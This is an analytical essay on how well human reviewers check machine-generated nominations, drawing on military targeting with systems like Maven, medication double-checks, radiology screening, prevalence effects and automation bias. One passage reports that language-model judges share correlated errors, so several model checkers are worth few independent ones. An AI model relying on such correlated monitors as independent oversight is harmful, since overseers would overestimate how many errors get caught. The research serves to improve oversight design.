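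As many as ten features of the print were broadly consistent with both men's fingers. The investigators concluded that the database had worked as intended. It returns the closest prints it holds, so a search of a huge database finds the prints "most likely to confuse an examiner". A fingerprint specialist told them that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started from a computer search.

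The FBI's verifiers knew that a colleague had already declared a match, so the four opinions weren't independent tests. The head of one unit told investigators that in thousands of identifications since he took over in 2001, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General acknowledged that careful first examiners might explain this record, but said that a verification step that screened out very little might also explain it.

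Passport offices have the same difficulty with face recognition software. The software returns a list of the stored photographs that most resemble an applicant's, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the same person. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports experiments in which participants got about half of these lists wrong. Trained officers, who checked an average of 60 lists a day at work, did no better than students.

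### Adding more approvers

An institution that doubts its reviewer can add a second one. Suppose the second reviewer works from separate evidence and, like the first, approves 90% of true nominations and 10% of false ones. Of the 1,809 people the first reviewer approved, she would approve 729 members and about 100 others, raising precision from 44.8% to 88%. But if the 999 false nominations got through because their phone records look like a member's, a second reviewer who reads the same records will approve most of them too. If she approves 98% of the true nominations that reach her and 90% of the false ones, precision rises only to 46.9%, and a third reviewer like her would raise it to 49.0%.

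Hospitals have long used second signatures, and many require two nurses to check a child's medicine. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, report on 298 nurses observed giving 5,140 doses, of which 3,563 required a double-check. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, and the required checks had no statistically significant association with fewer errors. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase, so a modest benefit is still possible.

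*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how such checks came about when hospital staff had to produce two signatures without enough people or time. The researchers called the checks "performative at best". One nurse, asked about a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts, said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

A second, independent check helps, but less than it would if the two checkers' misses were unrelated. In the randomised simulation reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses prepared medicines with errors planted among them. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. If two nurses each caught 66.3% and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 89%. Only experienced nurses gained from the second check. Early-career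 nurses caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they worked alone, so expecting a second check can make the first less effective.

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of correlated judges is worth:

effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Three approvers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of approvers with that correlation is worth more than two.

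Having other software check the first system's nominations may help less than expected, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different set of ten models was worth 3.5 independent judges. People share fewer mistakes, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, although this figure comes from pooled answers rather than from tracking individuals.

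### What never reaches the reviewer

Review of flagged cases can only shorten the list. The machine missed 100 of the 1,000 members, and the good reviewer can't recover them however carefully she reads, because they aren't in her queue. She rejects another 90, so together they miss 190.

Somebody has to look at unflagged cases to find the 100 that the machine missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food aid. When reviewers saw only the cases that the software flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target if the software caught every detectable error, and 17 did if it caught fewer. When ordinary review also covered unflagged cases, the numbers rose to 27 and 25. Even so, a second look at unflagged cases may find less than expected, because a member who looked ordinary to the machine will often look ordinary to an analyst too.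 *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests are positively dependent, the second detects a smaller share of the cases that the first missed than it would if they were independent.

The software may also discard choices that the reviewer would have wanted to consider. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI system highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The system has already filtered out other targets and readings of the data, so the commander can approve or decline the option shown but can't compare it with anything. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives the machine's recommendation too much weight. In 2003, two friendly aircraft were shot down partly because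 American Patriot missile crews trusted their system's classifications. Talbert doesn't count this as a triage trap because the crews had contrary evidence in front of them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Teaching commanders to distrust the machine may help them weigh the options on the screen, but it can't restore an option that the software has already removed. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. A likelihood ratio doesn't capture this problem either, because a reviewer could be excellent at telling whether a building is a command post and never learn that there was a better target next door.

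Talbert's evidence is thin, consisting mainly of contested press reports about Lavender and a training exercise in which software monitored hotel cameras. The software gave low priority to the feed showing a role-player leaving by a side exit in a simple disguise. An analyst recognised the person's walk only by rewinding the footage after another sensor had given reason for doubt. Human staff officers also discard options before a commander sees them, so software makes matters worse only if it discards more or leaves less trace of what it discarded. But the exercise illustrates how a lost option can be recovered, since the analyst had a second source of information and could still view footage that the software had ranked low.

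### The hours in a queue

At 30 minutes a file, the 10,890 nominations take 5,445 hours to review. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days would need 34 days, so if the army scanned the population every month, the next list would arrive before they finished. At 20 seconds a file, the whole list takes about 60 hours, or three hours for each analyst. At either speed, analysts who give every file equal time spend about 92% of it on people who don't belong to the group.

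Published figures give a rough idea of the pace the American military is aiming for. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would have taken 500 hours, or about 21 people working for the full 24 hours. A large headquarters could manage that, and it may have vetted many of the targets long before the war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Another CSET report, quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, gives the ultimate goal as 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a team of 20 shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That hourly rate is a goal, not a measurement, and "tactical decisions"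 may include much besides identifying targets.

High volume also changes how people review. Computer security is a close parallel, with software flagging suspicious events and analysts deciding which are real. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, though some reports give far higher numbers. Analysts who face a steady stream of mostly worthless alerts suppress whole categories of them, skim by severity and rely too much on their tools' severity scores, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Analysts who rely too much on those scores are no longer testing the alerts independently of the software.

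Hospital staff react similarly to alarms from patients' wearable monitors. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies of alerts found mainly negative effects, and some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two possible causes. People may be overloaded by the amount and difficulty of the work, or they may become less responsive to an alert they have seen many times. Giving each analyst fewer files would help with overload. If repetition is the cause, it would help more to stop sending her the same taxi driver's file every month.

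An overworked nurse ignores the alarm, but an overworked targeting analyst may approve the target if the system's design makes that the easiest response. Talbert gives the example of an interface on which approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts' use of a machine's advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. For half of the images they had ten seconds. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for the machine's wrong one in about 7% of cases, with or without the time limit. But when they did so under the time limit, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. They also gave the machine's estimate more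 weight under the time limit. There were only 19 such reversals in each condition, too few to detect a moderate change in frequency, and a countdown on a screen differs from the pressure of a long queue. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the machine's help than without it.

### When a fast check is enough

The likelihood ratio depends only on how differently a reviewer treats true and false nominations, not on how long she spends on them. Suppose software flags vehicles that might be missile launchers, and a reviewer checks a newer, sharper image of each one for launch tubes. If she approves 95% of the true nominations and 5% of the false ones, her likelihood ratio is 19. On a list with the same make-up as the army's, she would raise precision from 8.3% to 63%, and at 20 seconds a file she would finish in about 60 hours. An analyst who spends half an hour rereading the records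 behind a score could easily improve precision less.

Legal work offers some support for this. Courts can issue a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, and someone has to check that the claimant's papers meet the requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers whose software cited the relevant passages worked 24% to 34% faster than unaided reviewers and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. A reviewer can follow a citation to the original document and quickly see whether the software is right. She needs no separate source, because the question is what the document contains.

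Talbert also accepts that machines may have to act faster than people in missile defence, where a slow decision can be fatal. The need for speed is a reason to skip careful review, but it is not evidence that a quick review catches mistakes.

Fast review works for the launcher because the answer is visible in the new image. Phone records don't show whether a man who drives fighters around is a fighter himself, and 20 seconds is too short to ask someone who knows him.

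## How expected frequency changes what reviewers catch

The good reviewer in the examples above approves 90% of true nominations and 10% of false ones, whatever list she works on. Real reviewers are less consistent, because people tend to miss things they expect to be rare and to report things they expect to be common even when they are absent. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Because of it, the share of real targets on a list changes how a reviewer judges each file.

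### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) published the best-known demonstration, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their volunteers looked for targets in artificial images of baggage, with no time limit. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that other experiments have found much the same in simpler tasks, such as spotting a T among Ls.

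Because volunteers have little practice and nothing at stake, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to a hospital's normal screening work under fictitious names. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The extra cancers raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

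The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The radiologists also raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. A positive reading was about equally strong evidence of cancer in both settings, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in the clinic and 3.3 in the laboratory.

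The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on them, although Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, not more. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each inserted case, so the researchers had to treat the whole practice as a single reader. They could not have made half of the clinic's cases cancers, because the staff would have noticed at once.

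People miss very rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, uses data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of bags. The game had 78 illegal items and supplied about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found those only 27% of the time. The logarithm of an item's frequency accounted for 92% of the variation in how often players found it.

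People playing the phone game seem to have adjusted to how often each kind of item appeared, not just to how often contraband appeared overall. Mitroff points out that this matters in medicine, because a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. However, security officers may behave differently from people playing a game, and some of the rare items in the game may also have been harder to recognise.

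### Stricter, but no less able

Rarity could cause these misses by making reviewers worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower discrimination) or by making them require more evidence before they report a target (a stricter criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, separated the two effects by pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials (usually 2% to 5%) with one in which they appeared in 40% to 60%.

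Hedges' g measures each change as the difference between the two conditions divided by the spread among participants. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), with the minus sign meaning that people were stricter when targets were rare. If people's criteria follow a normal curve, the average person searching for rare targets is stricter than about 96% of people searching for common ones. For d′, g was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), so the pooled data show no reliable change in discrimination.

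The true average shift may well be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers or journals leave weak results unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies explain the pattern better. They also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects they identified. The direction of the shift is more certain than its size, since they expect the result of a new study to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, entirely on the strict side.

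Professional searchers, who in these studies were radiologists and airport security officers, also showed the effect, and the meta-analysis found no reliable difference between them and novices. Knowing that a rare target matters doesn't seem to help much. Wolfe told Scientific American, in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this part of their behaviour. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when rarer targets earned larger rewards, frequency still affected what people found more than reward did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

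### When to say yes and when to stop looking

Someone searching a cluttered image must decide whether each item she looks at is a target and when to give up and call the image empty. The leading account of the prevalence effect gives each decision its own threshold. The identification threshold is how much evidence she needs to call an item a target, and the quitting threshold is how long she will search an image before moving on. When targets are rare, she raises the identification threshold and lowers the quitting threshold. She then misses some targets that she looked at and dismissed, and others that she never looked at.

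Wolfe and Michael Van Wert developed this account from an experiment in which two dozen people searched simulated baggage for weapons, which were in nearly every bag in some conditions. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* reports that people did not adjust their search time equally to different odds of finding something. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) provides evidence for the quitting threshold. In that study, 141 students looked for a T among 24 similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of the displays. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" were much more accurate, and search time and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79.

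Quitting a search early is often sensible. Wolfe compares it to picking blueberries, where a good forager leaves a bush once it yields less than the average for the field, even though berries remain. The same habit is dangerous in a clinic because it can leave a tumour undetected.

Some psychologists explain the misses differently. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff argued that people who have answered "absent" hundreds of times press the key too quickly, and that they miss few targets if they can correct themselves. Peltier and Becker report that other laboratories failed to reproduce this result, and Mitroff later published the study of Airport Scanner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays, and blamed drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Drifting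 attention could easily explain why someone misses a knife in a crowded X-ray, but it less naturally explains wrong answers about a single item in the middle of the screen, where the prevalence effect also occurs.

An analyst who searches satellite images for launchers needs one threshold for deciding whether an object is a launcher and another for deciding when to stop searching. An analyst who reads a file on one nominated man has no image to search, so the first threshold probably matters more. But she also has to decide how long to look for a reason to reject him, and she will probably stop sooner if she has read hundreds of files and seldom found such a reason. None of these studies tested this with targeting files.

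### The queue sets the expectation

The rarity of members in the population need not make the analyst strict, because she sees only the queue of nominations. The frequency of true targets in that queue is the machine's precision. In the population of a million, one resident in 1,000 is a member, but one nomination in 12 is, and with a high enough threshold nine in ten nominations would be.

Medicine has the same arrangement. Cancer might be present on 0.5% of images in a breast screening programme, but *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that it is much more common among images sent to a radiologist because an earlier screening looked suspicious. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe a similar process in hospital blood laboratories. An automated analyser examines the samples first, a technologist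 then sees a set with a higher rate of disease, and a pathologist sees a set with a higher rate still. These reviewers may all know that disease is rarer in the original population than in the cases they see.

Signal detection theory gives the criterion a reviewer should adopt if she wants to make as few mistakes as possible:

c = ln[(1 − precision) / precision] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. She should be neutral when half of the nominations are true, strict when fewer are and lenient when more are. Like d′, the formula assumes normal curves with equal spread, and it counts a wrongly approved nomination as no worse than a wrongly rejected one.

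The table applies it to the good reviewer, whose d′ is about 2.6, and to a second reviewer whose d′ is 1, perhaps because she has only phone records to go on.

| Reviewer's d′ | Precision of the queue | True nominations approved | False nominations approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 8.3% | 63% | 1.3% | 48 |
| 2.6 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 2.6 | 90% | 98% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 3% | 0.2% | 15 |
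| 1 | 50% | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 90% | 99.7% | 96% | 1.04 |

The good reviewer is equally skilled in both queues. Even so, she dismisses 37% of true nominations in the queue with 8.3% precision, where they are unusual, and approves 34% of wrong nominations when precision is 90% and wrong ones are unusual.

The lenient criterion reduces the reviewer's total mistakes. On a list of 1,000 nominations, 100 of them non-members, she would make about 48 mistakes, compared with 100 under a neutral criterion. But she would approve 34 non-members, compared with 10 under the neutral criterion. To return to a neutral criterion on this list, she would have to regard approving a non-member as nine times as bad as rejecting a member.

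The reviewer with a d′ of 1 approves almost everyone on the cleaner list, even if she is diligent and has enough time. When her evidence is weak and nine nominations in ten are right, she minimises her mistakes by approving nearly all of them. Her approvals then barely change the odds that a person is a member, so the result is close to having no review.

A cleaner list is still better overall. The good reviewer would approve about 14 of the 41 non-members on the 90% list that the army got by raising its threshold, compared with about 132 non-members on the list of 10,890. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the machine's threshold, and she catches a smaller share of the errors that remain on the cleaner list.

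Particular kinds of error can be even rarer. If one nomination in ten is wrong, perhaps only one in 500 is a taxi driver. Evidence from Airport Scanner suggests that a reviewer might learn to catch common mistakes, such as a wrong phone number, and still miss the taxi driver.

### When nine in ten are targets

Most experiments on the prevalence effect make targets rare, but testing what happens in a high-precision queue requires common targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. Its first study reanalyses two experiments in which American students looked at images of white blood cells and said whether each was a blast, an abnormal cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it. Before each block of images, the experimenters told them what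 share would be blasts.

In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks of images in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. In the other, 57 students began with blocks of 50% blasts, then one group saw only blocks with 10% and another only blocks with 90%. As blasts became more common, the students missed fewer of them but mistook more healthy cells for blasts. They missed 51.1% of the blasts in the 10% blocks and called more than half of the healthy cells blasts in the 90% blocks. The images came from the same set throughout, so the healthy cells had not become harder to recognise.

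Epping and colleagues then combined the answers of seven students at a time by majority vote, as companies do when they pay people to label data. Voting reduced the errors in nearly every condition, but it made the misses at 10% and the false alarms at 90% worse. The reason is simple. If each of three voters is right with probability p, and their answers are independent, the majority is right with probability

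p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 78% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Adding reviewers makes the panel more likely to reach whichever answer each reviewer already tends to give. In a queue where reviewers approve most wrong nominations, a panel that decides by majority will approve even more of them.

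These students were not trained reviewers. They judged single cells that no machine had nominated, and nobody's life depended on the answer. In a later experiment by Lyu and colleagues, novices classified similar images correctly 68% of the time and laboratory professionals 80%. The table suggests that expectation has more influence on people who discriminate poorly, so experts would probably have approved fewer of the healthy cells. But even a well-trained army analyst may discriminate poorly if she has only phone records.

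Expected frequency may also affect experts differently from novices. Lyu and colleagues describe an analysis by Trueblood and others in which it mainly shifted the answer novices were inclined to give before they looked. In experts, it had more effect on how they weighed what they saw in each image. If the same is true of analysts, telling them to be stricter may not fully correct the bias, because the file will look more convincing to an analyst who expects it to be right.

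### Rare impostors

A passport check resembles a high-precision queue because almost every traveller is the person in the photograph, and the officer is there to catch the exception. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed 25% of mismatches when half of the face pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite these figures as a reason to doubt tests in which half of the documents are false.

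Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested whether people who check identity documents for a living are better at matching faces to photographs. In their second experiment, 704 people each watched 100 videos of a person turning their head and compared each with a passport photograph. Some were bouncers and bartenders, others were border officers, police or security guards, and the rest had no such experience. The photograph showed a different person in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases.

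Participants made more mistakes on whichever kind of document was rare, accepting more of the false ones when those were rare and rejecting more of the genuine ones when those were. Professionals showed the same pattern. In this study d′ was also lower when the mix was uneven, unlike the average result in the meta-analysis. If that holds elsewhere, an uneven queue makes reviewers somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of case apart, as well as more biased.

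The participants had only two faces to compare, so they had little reason to stop early, and Weatherford and colleagues report that studies of identity checks have consistently failed to find early quitting. Identity checks are therefore a closer model than suitcase searches for reading a nominated man's file.

Reviewers can also form expectations from a machine's answers. Mueller and colleagues showed people 160 pairs of faces, of which 10% were mismatches. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with the output of a face recognition system. One group saw only the system's verdict, "match" or "mismatch", and another saw a similarity score. The group that saw only verdicts leaned more towards "match", even when judging a pair before they saw the system's verdict on it, because a long run of matches had led them to expect another.

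Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found a similar bias without telling participants how many mismatches to expect. Their 78 participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, with mismatch rates of 50%, 10% and 5%, and received a machine's advice but no feedback. They leaned considerably towards "match" in the two blocks with few mismatches, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The accuracy result is only weak evidence that rare mismatches are safe, because those two blocks contained just four and two mismatches.

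### When nobody tells the reviewer whether she was right

In many laboratory experiments, people learn after each answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about 0.97 larger on the g scale in studies with this feedback than in studies with no feedback. These experiments may therefore overstate the shift in jobs where people seldom learn the outcome. It is unclear whether summaries after each block of trials have the same effect, because all six estimates came from one publication.

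Reviewers learn how common targets are from feedback. If a reviewer rejects most files and keeps hearing that she was right, she learns that true targets are rare. Without feedback, she can't tell whether targets are rare or she is rejecting too many files.

Without feedback, people can shift in the opposite direction. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Similarly, as threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they judged more of the doubtful ones unethical.

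In targeting, this would predict the opposite of the prevalence effect. An analyst who rarely sees a clear fighter because her queue has low precision would start to count borderline men as fighters, and so approve more civilians such as taxi drivers. In a high-precision queue, she would question nominations more readily and catch more errors.

Lyu and colleagues tested both predictions with blood cells. They told 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals nothing about how common blasts would be, then reduced the share of blasts from 50% to 20%. With feedback after every answer, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast, the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed reliably. Among participants who had not yet received feedback, the criterion fell from 0.04 to −0.09 in novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 in professionals. These changes are in the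 same direction as Levari's but small enough to be chance.

The widening that Levari found seems to depend on how vague the category is. It is robust for colours, which have no exact boundaries, but Lyu and colleagues report weaker and less consistent results for categories with a clearer standard. The standard for a missile launcher is fairly clear, while "member of an armed group" can be as vague as "blue", particularly if the army hasn't decided whether a cook or a driver counts. Concept change is therefore a more serious possibility for lists of people than for lists of launchers.

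An expectation can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Some of the novices first did the version with feedback, then saw a new block without feedback in which half of the cells were blasts. They were as strict at the end of that block as at the start. An analyst who moves from a low-precision queue to a higher-precision one may likewise keep rejecting true nominations, and one who moves the other way may keep approving false ones.

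### What reviewers of nominations know

Targeting analysts seldom learn the outcome, let alone within seconds of deciding, so the experiments with constant feedback are a poor guide to the size of the effect in their work. But analysts can expect targets to be common or rare without any feedback, and Lyu and colleagues note that the prevalence effect still appears in that case. It appeared among the mammographers in Evans's clinic, who knew from their work that cancer is rare, and among Epping's students, whom the experimenters told how common targets were.

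Analysts may form such a belief from what a commander or vendor tells them about the system's accuracy, from high scores the system attaches to every file, or from their memory of the last list they worked on. Anyone who has heard that a system is right nine times in ten is in much the same position as the students who saw 90% blasts. An analyst who has a new system and no idea how good it is would be closer to the participants whom Lyu and colleagues told nothing. Her criterion might not move, or she might slowly widen her idea of what counts as a fighter. Which position reviewers are in depends on what their army tells them.

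Reviewers can also be told the wrong base rate. Suppose the army tells its analysts that 90% of the 10,890 people on the list are members, when only 8.3% are. The good reviewer adopts the lenient criterion that would suit such a list. She approves about 885 members and 3,354 non-members. With a neutral criterion, she would have approved 999 non-members.

The reviewer with a d′ of 1 approves about 897 members and 9,542 non-members, or 96% of the list. If nobody finds out which people were members, her superiors may take the approval rate as confirmation that the system is as accurate as they said.

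## How a machine's suggestion changes a reviewer's judgement

An army's statements about its system shape what an analyst expects of the whole list. Each file also shows her the machine's conclusion about one man, often before she has read anything else about him. Automation bias includes both following that conclusion against the available evidence and failing to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

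Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something the machine did not point out. Approving the taxi driver because he scored 0.81 would be an error of commission. The clearest errors of omission involve members the machine never flagged, since nobody opens their files. But an analyst can also miss evidence in a file she does open. If the software highlights the suspicious calls but not the taxi licence, she may overlook the licence.

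| Machine's answer | Truth | What the reviewer does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Non-member | Approves him | Commission |
| No flag | Member | Doesn't look for him | Omission |
| Member | Member | Rejects him | Aversion |
| Non-member | Non-member | Lists him anyway | Aversion |

When an analyst approves a false nomination, the same records might have misled her without the machine's suggestion. To measure any bias from the machine, researchers need to know what she would have concluded alone. One common measure is the number of "negative consultations", in which a person is right unaided, then sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer.

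### Why people defer

The simplest explanation is that accepting the machine's answer takes less effort than checking it. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, timed three Swedish radiologists as they read mammograms. Two readings of one woman's images took 21 seconds on average without an AI system's advice and 13 seconds with it. The software is often bought to save time, so the shorter reading is a problem only if the radiologists skipped checks that would have caught an error.

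People also learn to trust a machine that is repeatedly right, and they may look where it points. Older screening software draws a bright mark on the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite evidence that such marks capture attention automatically, even when researchers tell people to ignore them. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI system while a camera tracked their eyes, and they were more accurate with the system. According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, they also looked longer at the areas containing lesions and covered less of the rest of the breast, which is efficient if the machine has marked the right place.

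Diffused responsibility may be another cause. A person who shares a decision with a machine may feel that the checking is partly someone else's job. The evidence for this is weaker, because in most experiments people answer alone and face no consequences. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist at University Hospital Cologne, said in a Radiological Society of North America press release that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce the bias.

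Reviewers may defer even more to a colleague than to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI system or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI system. Replacing a machine's recommendation with a junior officer's would therefore not necessarily make an army's review more sceptical.

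### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

Suppose an analyst working alone is right about 70% of files, a machine is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, against 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for the analyst). If the machine were right about 99% of files, the analyst would be wrong in 98% of disagreements. If she wants to be right as often as possible and can't tell her good objections from her bad ones, she should defer to the machine. But if she always defers, she approves every false nomination and the review is useless. She adds something only if she can recognise the disagreements in which her own evidence is strong.

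Experiments suggest that people become less vigilant as machines improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A machine that sometimes fails visibly gives its users a reason to keep checking. Errors also become rarer as the machine improves, and the prevalence effect makes reviewers more likely to miss those that remain.

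When the machine makes fewer errors, the final list usually still improves, even if the analyst catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 nominations and she catches 60 of them, so 40 get through. If a new version makes only 50 errors, the final list is worse than before only if she catches fewer than ten. The danger is that the army keeps relying on her to catch 60% of the errors when she now catches far fewer.

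### Volunteers and a one-line message

Patterson and Kunar tested whether a plain message beside the image has the same effect as a mark on it. In four experiments, 152 volunteers without medical training searched mammograms for cancer. Each person saw 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had copied from another mammogram. A supposed computer system flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. The researchers chose this accuracy to resemble that of real systems. They told the volunteers only that the system would sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, and gave no feedback during the main test.

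Two of the experiments showed the message "Cancer Present" on flagged images, and the other two showed "Cancer Likely". Within each pair, one experiment showed no message on unflagged images, and the other showed "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Overall, volunteers missed more cancers on unflagged images than on flagged ones, and raised more false alarms on flagged healthy images than on unflagged ones. The message mainly moved their criterion, so that they required less evidence to report a cancer when the system had flagged the image and more when it hadn't. Their average d′ did not differ reliably between flagged and unflagged images. The system drew nothing on the image, so attention to a marked spot can't be the whole cause of automation bias.

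Some of this shift was reasonable, because 18% of flagged images (20 of 110) contained cancer, compared with 5% of unflagged ones (10 of 190). But the volunteers' reports were much more reliable than the machine's flags, since between 61% and 68% of the images they reported as cancers contained one. The study had no comparison group working without the machine, so it can't show how much of the shift was excessive.

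The gap in misses between flagged and unflagged images was larger when every image carried a message, and larger with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely". But volunteers missed the fewest cancers overall when flagged images carried "Cancer Present" and the others carried no message. Telling people that an image is clear may discourage them from searching further. In one experiment, where only flagged images carried a message and it was "Cancer Likely", people instead missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

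### Experts given wrong advice

Medical training does not remove the bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

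| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

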